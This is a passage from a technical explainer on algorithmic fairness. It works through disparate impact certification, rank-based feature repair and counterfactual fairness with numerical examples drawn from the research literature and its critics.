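Certificates have a larger gap, because a later predictor may select a smaller share of people than β. Suppose again that β is 0.4 in the records, and that the lowest BER is 0.46. Bob certifies the dataset because 0.46 is above the threshold of 0.45. But suppose 18% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have some feature, such as a particular qualification, and the groups are otherwise identical. A new predictor that selects exactly the people with this feature has a ratio of 0.10/0.18, or 0.56, which is well below four fifths.

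This is consistent with the theorem. As a guess of S, the new predictor has a BER of (0.10 + 0.82)/2, or 0.46, exactly the lowest value. But at a selection rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.4875 instead of 0.45. A lowest BER of 0.46 limits the parity gap to 8 points, and an 8-point gap matters more to the ratio when few people are selected:

| Selection rate in group 0 | Highest possible rate in group 1 | Ratio |
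|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 0.83 |
| 32% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.56 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.20 |

A lender could move down this table just by becoming more selective in a recession. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes useless as β approaches zero. They note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected group without hiring them, which would lower β and make discrimination harder to detect. When β is uncertain, they recommend using the lowest plausible value.

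*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a predictor's BER can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 at any level of disparate impact. To limit the ratio for every possible predictor, one needs a different quantity. McNamara and colleagues use η, the largest share of group 1 among people with any one combination of feature values. The worst possible ratio is then

P(S = 1)(1 − η) / [P(S = 0) η].

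In the qualification example, if the groups are equally large, η is 18/28 and the worst ratio is again 0.56. If some combination of features occurs only in group 1, η is 1 and the worst ratio is 0, however few people have that combination. This happens in Sharma's example, where a feature identifies only a few members of a group. The feature hardly affects the lowest BER, but a predictor that selects only those people excludes the other group completely.

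### Repairing features by rank

If Bob refuses to certify the data, Alice can ask for a repaired version. Feldman and colleagues repair a numerical feature by finding each person's rank within their own group and replacing their value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution. In symbols, a person in group s with value x receives

x̃ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(x)),

where F_s(x) is the share of group s with values up to x, and F_A⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in the common distribution A. With two groups, A lies halfway between them at every rank.

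Their example uses made-up scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. If the scores follow bell curves, guessing "woman" for anyone above about 471 has a BER of roughly 0.15. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 were each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both now score 625, two standard deviations above the new mean. The two groups' scores now have the same distribution, so the score alone doesn't help predict S.

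The repair keeps the order of people within each group and doesn't change the recorded outcomes. This is meant to let Alice's algorithm still select the stronger candidates in each group. Feldman and colleagues compare this to the Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas, which also ranks people within their own group.

Repairing a new applicant's data with this method requires knowing the applicant's group, as Gambs points out, and some applicants may not want to disclose it. Gambs also warns that moving everyone to an intermediate distribution can produce unrealistic records, such as a high school student with a PhD. The method works only on ordered features and can't repair yes-or-no features. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, explain that it would give every "yes" the same new value and every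 "no" another, so the feature would reveal as much about S as before.

### Partial repair

Full repair may remove information that Alice needs, so Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair. In their geometric version, each value moves a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. In their combinatorial version, values move by rank instead of by distance, which can change the order of people within a group. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the combinatorial version makes the data steadily fairer as λ increases.

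del Barrio and colleagues show that geometric repair can move values most of the way without hiding S at all. Suppose scores in one group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores in the other between 5 and 6. Full repair moves both groups to the range from 2.5 to 3.5. With λ = 0.8, the first group moves to the range from 2 to 3 and the second to the range from 3 to 4. These ranges don't overlap, so anyone can still tell the groups apart perfectly. At λ = 0.9 they overlap by half, and the lowest BER jumps to 0.25.

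The repair brings the groups' scores closer together, but the BER depends on how much their distributions overlap. Del Barrio and colleagues instead propose giving each person the fully repaired score with probability λ and otherwise keeping the original. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.8 the lowest achievable BER is at least 0.4. However, two people in the same group with the same original score can end up with very different repaired scores.

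### Repairing one feature at a time

With several features, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately. This can fail completely. Suppose a dataset has two numerical features, and each takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in both groups. In group 1 the two features are always equal, and in group 0 they are always opposite:

| First feature | Second feature | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 |
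|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair doesn't change it. Guessing S from either feature alone gives a BER of 1/2. But comparing the two features reveals every person's group, so the lowest possible BER is 0.

Dropping a column isn't a reliable solution either. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two features together acted as a proxy for S. Removing one of them and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

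Johndrow and Lum solve the problem by repairing the features in a chain. They adjust the first feature for S, then the second for both S and the first, and so on. Among people in the table whose first feature is 1, the second feature is always 1 in group 1 and always 0 in group 0, so the repair has to give both groups the same mix of zeros and ones. The pair then reveals nothing about S. The method requires a model of how each feature depends on all the earlier ones. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes the chained method but repairs each feature separately in its own application, so the features may still reveal S jointly.

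On real data, separate repair can still remove most of the disparity. del Barrio and colleagues tested it on the Adult income records with five numerical features. Without repair, a logistic regression classifier gave women favourable predictions at 0.50 times the men's rate. Repairing each feature separately raised the ratio to 0.94, and repairing all five together raised it to 1. The classifier was also slightly more accurate after joint repair, misclassifying 20.8% of people instead of 21.3% after separate repair. But a good ratio for one classifier doesn't mean that no classifier can predict S from the features.

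A related repair made S easier to predict. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a method that removes the linear correlation between each feature and S, adjusting the features by simple arithmetic instead of by rank. They then used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables, to predict S. On US census data about income, the repair raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 100%. Its accuracy after the repair was also 100% on the other seven datasets.

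Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the repair itself leaked S, because it changed each person's features in a way that depended on their group. For example, subtracting 1.7 from every age in one group and adding 1.7 in the other would remove a 3.4-year difference between the group averages. But ages recorded as whole numbers would then end in .3 in the first group and .7 in the second. When the researchers repaired only TabPFN's training examples and left the test data unchanged, its accuracy on the income data fell to 53.8%. So one classifier's failure to predict S after a repair is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

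### Experiments on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tested certification and repair on three datasets:

- The Ricci data cover 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam that became the subject of a US Supreme Court case. S is whether the person is white.
- The German credit data contain 1,000 people with good or bad credit. S is whether the person is young or old, divided at age 25.
- The Adult data contain 48,842 people with incomes above or below $50,000. S is sex.

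They removed features without a natural order and made 21 versions of each dataset, one unrepaired and the others with different amounts of each kind of partial repair. For each version they measured how well a classifier could predict S, and whether classifiers trained to predict the outcome had disparate impact. They used three kinds of classifier.

Versions with a BER above the threshold almost never led to disparate impact. The few exceptions were very close to the threshold, and the researchers attribute them to errors in estimating β. These results support the method, but they cover only three kinds of classifier, so they can't establish a claim about all classifiers.

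Predictions from all three unrepaired datasets failed the 80 percent rule, and predictions from the repaired datasets passed it. The researchers also measured how much utility was lost, defining utility as one minus the BER in predicting the recorded outcome. Full repair reduced utility only from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German credit, which is no better than guessing.

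The German result is surprising because the repair keeps people's order within each age group, so a feature that distinguished good borrowers from bad ones of the same age should still do so. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recorded credit decisions are the cause, and they report that other fairness methods also lost accuracy on this dataset. They warn that recorded outcomes may be a poor measure of merit. For the Ricci data, they counted a decision as correct if it matched the result of applying the original 70% pass mark, so a loss of utility there means only that the repaired scores led to different promotions.

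They also repaired the Adult data for race and sex together, treating each combination as its own group. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race or sex alone, rather than their sum. They think the size of the dataset helped, since even the smaller groups had enough people for reliable rankings. Splitting the 118 people in the Ricci dataset by several attributes would leave very few in each group.

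## Counterfactual fairness: whether changing the attribute would change the outcome

A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues define this for predictors, using a structural causal model. Write Ŷ_s for the prediction a person would receive if S were set to s. Then Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x in group s,

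P(Ŷ_s = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_s′ = y | X = x, S = s)

for every prediction y and every other group s′.

Both sides describe the same person, because both start from that person's actual features and group. The features may change when S changes, as the postcode can in the lending file. Only the background variables U and anything else that S does not cause stay fixed.

The version for a dataset has Y in place of Ŷ:

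P(Y_s = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Y_s′ = y | X = x, S = s).

CFGAN, a neural network that generates synthetic records, uses this version, which extends the original definition. Kusner and colleagues deliberately kept the outcome Y separate from the prediction Ŷ. Suppose Y records whether borrowers repay, and members of group 0 default more often because prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from that group. A predictor that correctly identified every default would still be unfair, because some of those borrowers would have had jobs and repaid if they had belonged to group 1. Kusner and colleagues therefore use Y to train a predictor but don't assume that Y is fair. Silva (2024), one of those colleagues, rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to statistical parity in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, and calls judging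 an existing outcome "a task which we did not aim at".

### The three steps

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the person's background variables U from the evidence.
2. Replace the equation for S with the new value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on S, keeping U as inferred.

Take a southern applicant in group 0 of the lending file. Under the structural equations given earlier, members of group 0 live in the north if U₁ is below 0.1, so this applicant's U₁ lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1. Now set S to 1. Members of group 1 live in the north if U₁ is below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 8/9, for this applicant. The lender approves 80% of northerners and 30% of southerners, so the chance of approval would have been 8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.3, or about 74%. The same steps give the other rows:

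| Applicant | Chance of approval | Chance in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1, north | 80% | 36% |
| S = 1, south | 30% | 30% |
| S = 0, north | 80% | 80% |
| S = 0, south | 30% | 74% |

The recorded outcomes are therefore unfair to 180 of the 200 applicants. The other 20 would have lived in the same postcode either way.

These figures use only X and S as evidence, but an auditor could also use the recorded decision. If the lender refused the southern applicant, U₂ must be at least 0.3, and the chance that the applicant would have been approved in group 1 is 8/9 × 0.5/0.7, or about 63%. Kusner and colleagues consider such calculations useful for assessing existing decisions, but leave them out of their definition because a predictor that hasn't been built can't serve as evidence about a person.

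Sometimes the evidence determines U exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In the example's causal model, income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. The authority's fraud predictor is fair to Bob if it gives the same prediction for both incomes.

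### The red car in numbers

Kusner and colleagues' car insurer, which overcharges one group for its taste in red cars, shows how fair outcomes can lead to unfair predictions. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, drawn from the same standard normal distribution in both groups, and let X measure how red the driver's car is:

X = U + 2S.

Let Y = 500 + 100U be a driver's expected yearly claims in dollars. Changing a driver's group would change the colour of the car but not the claims, so the outcomes are counterfactually fair. They also satisfy statistical parity, since U has the same distribution in both groups.

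The features do badly on epsilon-fairness. X is centred on 0 in group 0 and on 2 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The best way to predict a driver's group from X is to guess group 1 when X is above 1 and group 0 otherwise. This rule misclassifies about 16% of each group, so the lowest BER is about 0.16.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the insurer fits a linear regression of claims on colour alone. The best line is 450 + 50X. If the insurer also includes S, the regression gives 500 + 100X − 200S.

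| Group | U | Colour X | Expected claims | Prediction from X | Prediction from X and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 0 | 2 | $500 | $550 | $500 |
| S = 0 | 0 | 0 | $500 | $450 | $500 |
| S = 1 | 1 | 3 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| S = 0 | 1 | 1 | $600 | $500 | $600 |

With colour alone, every driver's prediction would be $100 higher in group 1 than in group 0. Adding S removes this difference. Changing S from 0 to 1 adds 2 to X, which raises the prediction by $200, but the term −200S subtracts the same amount. The regression in effect recovers U, since X − 2S = U, and it is also more accurate than the regression on colour alone.

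The fair predictor still gives different predictions to some drivers with the same X. Of two drivers with X = 2, the one in group 1 has U = 0 and a prediction of $500, while the one in group 0 has U = 2 and a prediction of $700. These two people differ in aggressiveness, whereas counterfactual fairness compares predictions for one person whose group changes but whose aggressiveness stays the same.

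Including S works here only because S has no effect on claims. Suppose red cars cost more to repair, so that each unit of X adds $20 to Y. The regression becomes 500 + 120X − 200S, which equals 500 + 120U + 40S, so each person's prediction would be $40 higher in group 1. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar problem with arrest records. Segregated housing influences where people of each race live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A model trained on neighbourhood and race would reproduce the effect of policing even if people of every race broke the law equally often.

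### Predictors built from what S does not cause

A predictor Ŷ = g(W) is counterfactually fair if W contains only variables that S doesn't cause, directly or through other variables. W may include U.

To prove this, note that neither S nor any effect of S can be a cause of W, because W would then be an effect of S, which contradicts the assumption. The model can therefore compute W from the background variables U without using S, so changing S leaves W the same for every value of U. Both sides of the definition use the same inferred distribution of U, so g(W) has the same distribution on both sides.

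The same proof applies to recorded outcomes. If no chain of arrows leads from S to Y, the outcomes are counterfactually fair. The converse is false. The insurer's regression uses both S and an effect of S, but it is counterfactually fair because the two influences cancel.

This result oddly allows a predictor to use a mother's race and still be counterfactually fair with respect to her child's race, because the mother's race is a cause of the child's race rather than an effect. Kusner and colleagues respond that the mother's race should then count as a sensitive attribute too. Silva later clarified that the definition doesn't require this, and that people have to decide which attributes to protect.

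### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. They describe three levels of causal assumption, each stronger than the last.

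At level 1, a predictor uses only recorded features that S doesn't cause. This requires knowing which features those are, but it doesn't require any equations. The researchers believed that race and sex affected both GPA and LSAT scores, so they had no features left to use.

At level 2, the modeller adds unobserved causes. The researchers assumed that each student has some level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, which influences GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and used the estimate to predict first-year grades.

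At level 3, the equations determine the unobserved part exactly. The researchers predicted GPA from race and sex alone and subtracted the prediction from each student's actual GPA. They did the same for LSAT scores and used the two remainders to predict first-year grades.

They trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest, measuring the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better:

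| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The level 3 model's error was about 5% higher than the full model's. The researchers intended part of this increase, because they believed the first-year grades were biased by race and sex.

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary models were counterfactually fair. Assuming the level 2 model was true, they generated data for students with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though less for the unaware model. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT scores. This test can't show whether the level 2 assumptions hold for real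 students. They defend it as a test of how the method performs when its assumptions are correct.

### Equal chances and equal decisions

Suppose a lender approves members of group 1 born in even-numbered months and members of group 0 born in odd-numbered months. Changing anyone's group would reverse the lender's decision. Whether this counts as unfair depends on which version of the definition one uses. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) sets out three, from strongest to weakest:

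- Each individual's decision must stay the same. The lender fails this for everyone.
- The chance of approval must stay the same given a person's recorded data. The lender fails this if the file includes birth months. If it doesn't, everyone appears to have a chance of about one half in either group, and the lender passes.
- The average approval rate must stay the same. The lender passes, assuming equally many people are born in odd and even months.

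Kusner and colleagues' definition is the middle one. They reject the average version because it would allow a decision-maker to favour half of the people and disfavour the other half. They also discuss a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability 1:

P(Ŷ_s = Ŷ_s′ | X = x, S = s) = 1.

A predictor satisfies both versions if it is a fixed function of U and of features that S doesn't cause. Silva regards the cases where the two versions differ as essentially useless. This is a reasonable reply for predictors, because someone can design them to avoid such cases. It is weaker for recorded outcomes, because nobody designed the lender's past decisions to avoid them, and the lender can pass just because the file lacks a column.

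Some methods do not require a person's outcome to match their counterfactual outcome. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers one background variable V from a person's record and draws new random values for the remaining noise. That noise might include whether a distracting neighbour kept a student from finishing homework, so the counterfactual student can differ from the real one by luck alone. Under the paper's assumptions, counterfactual fairness becomes statistical parity among people with the same V.

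### Total and path-specific effects

The definition so far concerns the total effect of S along all chains of arrows, and effects along different chains can cancel. Silva discusses an example from a survey by Plečko and Bareinboim in which belonging to group 1 lowers an employee's performance by one unit but raises their pay by one unit for the same performance. Nobody's pay would change if their group changed, so the recorded salaries are counterfactually fair. Yet of two employees who perform equally well, the one in group 1 earns more. Silva replies that the example misapplies the definition because it contains no predictor. The example remains a problem for anyone who wants to use the outcome version on a file of salaries.

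Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, raise the opposite concern, that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the sensitive attribute S as illegitimate. In the Berkeley admissions data, sex affects admission partly through the choice of department, and someone who considers that choice legitimate would not want to count this effect as unfair.

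Kusner and colleagues offer a path-specific version for such cases. The user lists the paths from S to Y that are unfair, and features that lie on none of those paths keep their actual values when S changes. If only the direct path from sex to admission is listed, the test is whether a woman who applied to department C would have had the same chance of admission as a man applying to department C. In the lending file, keeping the postcode at its actual value would make the recorded outcomes fair, because the lender's equation doesn't include S. The disagreement in conditional fairness about which factors are legitimate becomes a disagreement about which causal paths are legitimate.

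Boeschoten and colleagues add that a correction for one recorded outcome may not extend to what that outcome is meant to measure. They studied health-care data in which cost was used as a proxy for health. At the same risk score, black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients, and blocking the path from race to predicted cost only slightly reduced this difference. The difference shrank much more when they treated health as an unobserved cause of several measures, including cost and chronic conditions.

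### Equations that experiments cannot check

Suppose half of each group passes a test, and a lender approves exactly those who pass. In one model, half of each group has a hidden trait, and only people with the trait pass, whatever their group. In another, people with the trait pass in group 1 and people without it pass in group 0. Both models predict the same data, and half of each group would still pass under either model if an experimenter could assign group membership at random. But changing a person's group would never change their result in the first model and would always reverse it in the second.

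To tell the models apart, one would have to observe the same person in both groups at once. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, including experimental data. Silva gives a version with continuous variables, where the question is whether a person's random noise stays the same when S changes.

Kusner and colleagues respond that a causal model should be treated as a conjecture, open to revision when new data contradict it. They suggest requiring approximate fairness in all plausible models when there are several. They also argue that relying on average effects doesn't avoid the problem, because saying that an average hides no offsetting harms is itself a counterfactual claim. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes making such assumptions explicit as an advantage. This lets critics challenge a particular equation,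 but it doesn't give them data that could settle the dispute.

### Changing a person's race or sex

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to the second step, setting S to a new value. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact. The paper argues that this assumption fails for social categories, because many of their supposed effects are part of what the categories are.

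They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, even though one could draw an arrow from "Catholic" to Mass attendance. If all Catholics went to a temple on Saturdays instead, the category would mean something else, and there would be no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means socially. In the lending file, the corresponding question is whether living in a segregated neighbourhood is an effect of race or part of it. If it is part of race, one can't first change S and then work out the new postcode.

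They also ask why discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind. But earlobes have no social significance, so this isn't the kind of discrimination the law addresses. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. On this view, a model that isolates sex from its social consequences removes what made the discrimination objectionable.

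Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that one has to say what race is before supposing that someone's race were different. Some philosophers deny that races exist, and others consider race a product of history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart think neither view fits the idea of setting a variable, which leaves a biological view that they reject as scientifically outdated. Their description of counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same isn't quite right, since the effects of S may change too. But their question of how anyone knows which facts about a person don't depend on race does apply to the actual definition.

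Kusner and colleagues reply that setting S is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own. For example, researchers have randomised the names on job applications to change the race that employers perceive. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study, in which applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what a perception of race is. Such experiments also can't detect the disparity in the lending file, because the lender ignores S and the whole disparity comes through the postcode. Changing the name on an application would change nothing, and it can't show where the applicant would have lived if S had been different.

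Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply, using the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade, say from crimson to cyan. We can still say that redness causes the pecking, because "red" is a coarser description of the shade. They likewise treat race as a coarser description of a person's appearance, ancestry and social position, so changing race means changing some of these. This makes the counterfactual meaningful, but the modeller has to specify which attributes make up race, and different specifications can give different verdicts.

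Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that an effect of race need not hold everything else equal. It can also compare responses to people whose other traits are typical of their groups. Leavitt reanalysed a campaign experiment that tested whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The effect was indistinguishable from zero with other traits held equal, but voters did prefer Hispanic candidates when those traits varied with ethnicity. Both effects are causal, but each compares a voter's responses to two different candidates, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition requires supposing that one person had a different ethnicity.

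### The choice of causal graph

Even if changing the sensitive attribute S makes sense, the fairness result can depend on a single arrow in the causal graph. Valério and colleagues generated 1,000 records with S and two features, then trained three classifiers on the features. They used an algorithm to search for causal graphs that fit the data. For each graph, they computed how many unfavourable predictions would become favourable if S changed from 0 to 1.

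| Assumption about the graph | Share of unfavourable predictions that change |
|---|---|
| None | 21–22% |
| The features do not cause S | 58–60% |
| S does not cause the first feature | under 1% |
| S does not cause the second feature | 18–19% |

Every row uses the same data and the same three classifiers, and the ranges cover all three. With no assumptions, the 95% intervals ran from zero to at least 60%, so the audit was inconclusive. The intervals in the second and third rows were narrower but did not overlap, so a narrow interval is little reassurance if the assumption behind it is wrong.

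Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers trained on COMPAS, a set of court records from Florida used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They assumed that race, age and sex were not caused by any other column or by one another. Under this assumption, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been black. On the Adult income data, they found no clear unfairness without such assumptions, but were confident of unfairness against women once they added them. Their method also assumes that there are no hidden variables, and they used linear equations.

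Listing every possible graph is rarely practical, since ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) avoids the need for a complete graph by finding features that S can't affect, even when the direction of some arrows is unknown. A predictor that uses only those features is counterfactually fair if the known part of the graph is correct. This helps people building a new predictor, if any such features exist, but not an auditor judging recorded outcomes, because the auditor can't choose which facts influenced past decisions.

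## When counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, and when it does not

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with themselves, while statistical parity compares two groups made up of different people. To get from one to the other, each group has to show what would have happened to the members of the other group. This assumption is ignorability. For outcomes it reads

Y_s ⊥ S for each value s,

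where Y_s is the outcome a person would have if S were set to s. A randomised trial makes ignorability true by design, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Nobody runs a trial that assigns race or sex, so someone has to argue for the assumption.

### From individuals to groups

Suppose recorded outcomes are counterfactually fair. Then for members of group 0 with any features x,

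P(Y_0 = 1 | X = x, S = 0) = P(Y_1 = 1 | X = x, S = 0).

Statistical parity follows in four steps:

1. Average both sides over the features of group 0. This gives P(Y_0 = 1 | S = 0) = P(Y_1 = 1 | S = 0).
2. Members of group 0 already have S = 0, so Y_0 is their recorded outcome. The left side is therefore P(Y = 1 | S = 0).
3. By ignorability, the right side equals P(Y_1 = 1 | S = 1).
4. For members of group 1, Y_1 is the recorded outcome, so the right side is P(Y = 1 | S = 1).

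Only step 3 uses ignorability. Replacing Y with Ŷ gives the same proof for predictors.

The structural equations for the lending file satisfy ignorability, because the background variables have the same distribution in both groups. As calculated earlier, members of group 0 would have had an average chance of 75% if they had belonged to group 1, which is the rate group 1 actually had. So an auditor who accepts ignorability can conclude from the parity gap alone that the outcomes aren't counterfactually fair. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same implication for the Berkeley admissions, assuming no hidden causes. Under that assumption, Berkeley's gap would rule out counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike, because the definition also counts the effect of sex on the choice of department.

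Suppose instead that where a person's grandparents lived affects both their group and their postcode, and that S itself affects nothing. Changing anyone's S would leave their chance of a loan the same, so the outcomes are counterfactually fair, yet the 40-point gap remains. The argument fails at step 3, because the approval rate for members of group 0 would still have been 35% if they had belonged to group 1.

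A weaker conclusion would hold if the file recorded where the grandparents lived. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates among people who share the common causes of S and Y, as long as the features include those causes. This is conditional fairness, with the common causes as the legitimate factors.

A trait that is correlated with S but not caused by it can have the same effect on a predictor. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change sex-related features in photos of faces, such as beards and jawlines, and had people discard the bad edits. They then trained a classifier to recognise blond hair and to give the same answer for both versions of a photo. It changed its answer for 2.5% of the test pairs, compared with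 10.3% for an ordinary classifier. But the largest gap between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47 to 51 points. This measure is called equalised odds and differs from parity, but Jung and colleagues' explanation applies to both. A classifier may rely on a trait such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but, in their causal model, not caused by it. Someone who considers hair length an effect of sex would want the edits to change it too, and might not call the classifier counterfactually fair.

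Predictors raise a further problem, because developers usually have to estimate the background variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity for predictors whose background variables can be worked out exactly from X and S, and note that it need not otherwise. Suppose half of each group has some talent. A test reveals the talent in group 1, but everyone in group 0 fails it. A lender who approves anyone with an estimated chance of talent above 60% will approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, where the estimate is always 50%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the lender's rule isn't counterfactually fair, since a talented member of group 1 would have been refused in group 0. But it shows that choosing a trait unaffected by S isn't enough if S affects the estimate of that trait.

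### Applicants are a selected group

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that most causal models in the fairness literature assume ignorability, often implicitly. Ignorability holds whenever the background variables are independent of one another and nothing in the model causes S.

Fawkes and colleagues take the law school data as an example. Under ignorability, if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have resembled, on average, the women who did apply. They would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and their grades as a group would have matched those of the female applicants. Fawkes and colleagues find this doubtful, since society may discourage some women from a career in law. The assumption would have been plainly false in the 1950s, when most men at college would probably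 not have been there had they been born female.

They accept ignorability for birth sex in a whole country, at least as an approximation, because birth sex is close to random. They reject it for race because a child's race is correlated from the start with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Most datasets cover only people who applied for something, and this selection can violate ignorability even for sex.

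Suppose a population has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each are strong candidates. Sex has no effect on strength. All the men apply to a school, but only 60 women do: the 50 strong ones and 10 others. The school admits every strong applicant and rejects the rest. Changing an applicant's sex would not change their strength, so the decisions are counterfactually fair. But they do not satisfy statistical parity, because the school admits 50% of the men who apply and 83% of the women.

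Fawkes and colleagues prove that if ignorability holds in the whole population, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity among the selected people if and only if ignorability also holds among them. It does if the dataset covers everyone or is a random sample. When selection depends on both sex and the features, ignorability holds among the selected people only if the influences happen to balance exactly.

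An analyst who sees only the 160 applicants and assumes ignorability will fit a model that wrongly treats being female as a cause of strength, because 83% of the women and 50% of the men are strong. A predictor that corrects for this supposed effect has to admit equal shares of both sexes, so it will turn down some strong women or admit some weaker men. Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model that assumes ignorability satisfies parity in the data the model fits. They argue that if the model is wrong, the method achieves only parity.

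Data can sometimes show that ignorability fails. For ignorability to hold after selection, changing a person's sex would have to multiply their chance of selection by the same factor for every combination of features, namely the ratio of the two sexes' overall selection rates. In the Adult income records, women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be included, so every woman's chance would have to be about 2.1 times as high had she been a man. But Adult includes everyone in the source census data who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100. A woman who meets these rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible. Therefore, if sex is ignorable in the population, no model of the usual kind gives the right counterfactuals for this file.

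### The candidate with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues also describe a case in which the usual models seem unfair. Suppose S is a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who has it and still earns the grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done very well without it. But a model that assumes ignorability implies that, without the disability, applicants who have it would on average have looked like the other applicants. A predictor based on that model treats this candidate as an average applicant without the disability.

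Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can give such candidates credit. Suppose two applicants both have a GPA of 3.0, and one of them has a disability. That applicant would have had 3.6 without the disability, and the other would have had 2.4 with it. A predictor that averages each applicant's actual and counterfactual GPAs is counterfactually fair, because the average doesn't depend on which GPA is the actual one. It gives the applicant with the disability 3.3 and the other applicant 2.7.

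This works if the model correctly represents the disability as lowering grades. But if the only students with the disability who apply are exceptional, the two groups of applicants may have the same average GPA. A model that is fitted to those applicants and assumes ignorability will find that the disability has no effect on the average grade, so it will give no credit for it. Silva's reply therefore defends the definition, but not models fitted to selected data. Silva agrees that selection is an extremely important problem.

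### Parity without counterfactual fairness

The converse fails even when ignorability holds, as a version of the earlier example with a test and a hidden trait shows. Let the trait U be a fair coin, independent of S, and let Y = X in both models:

- Model 1: X = U.
- Model 2: X = U if S = 0, and X = 1 − U if S = 1.

| S | U | Outcome in model 1 | Outcome in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
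| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of each group has the favourable outcome in both models, so statistical parity holds. As before, no experiment could distinguish the models. But only model 1 is counterfactually fair, because changing S reverses every outcome in model 2.

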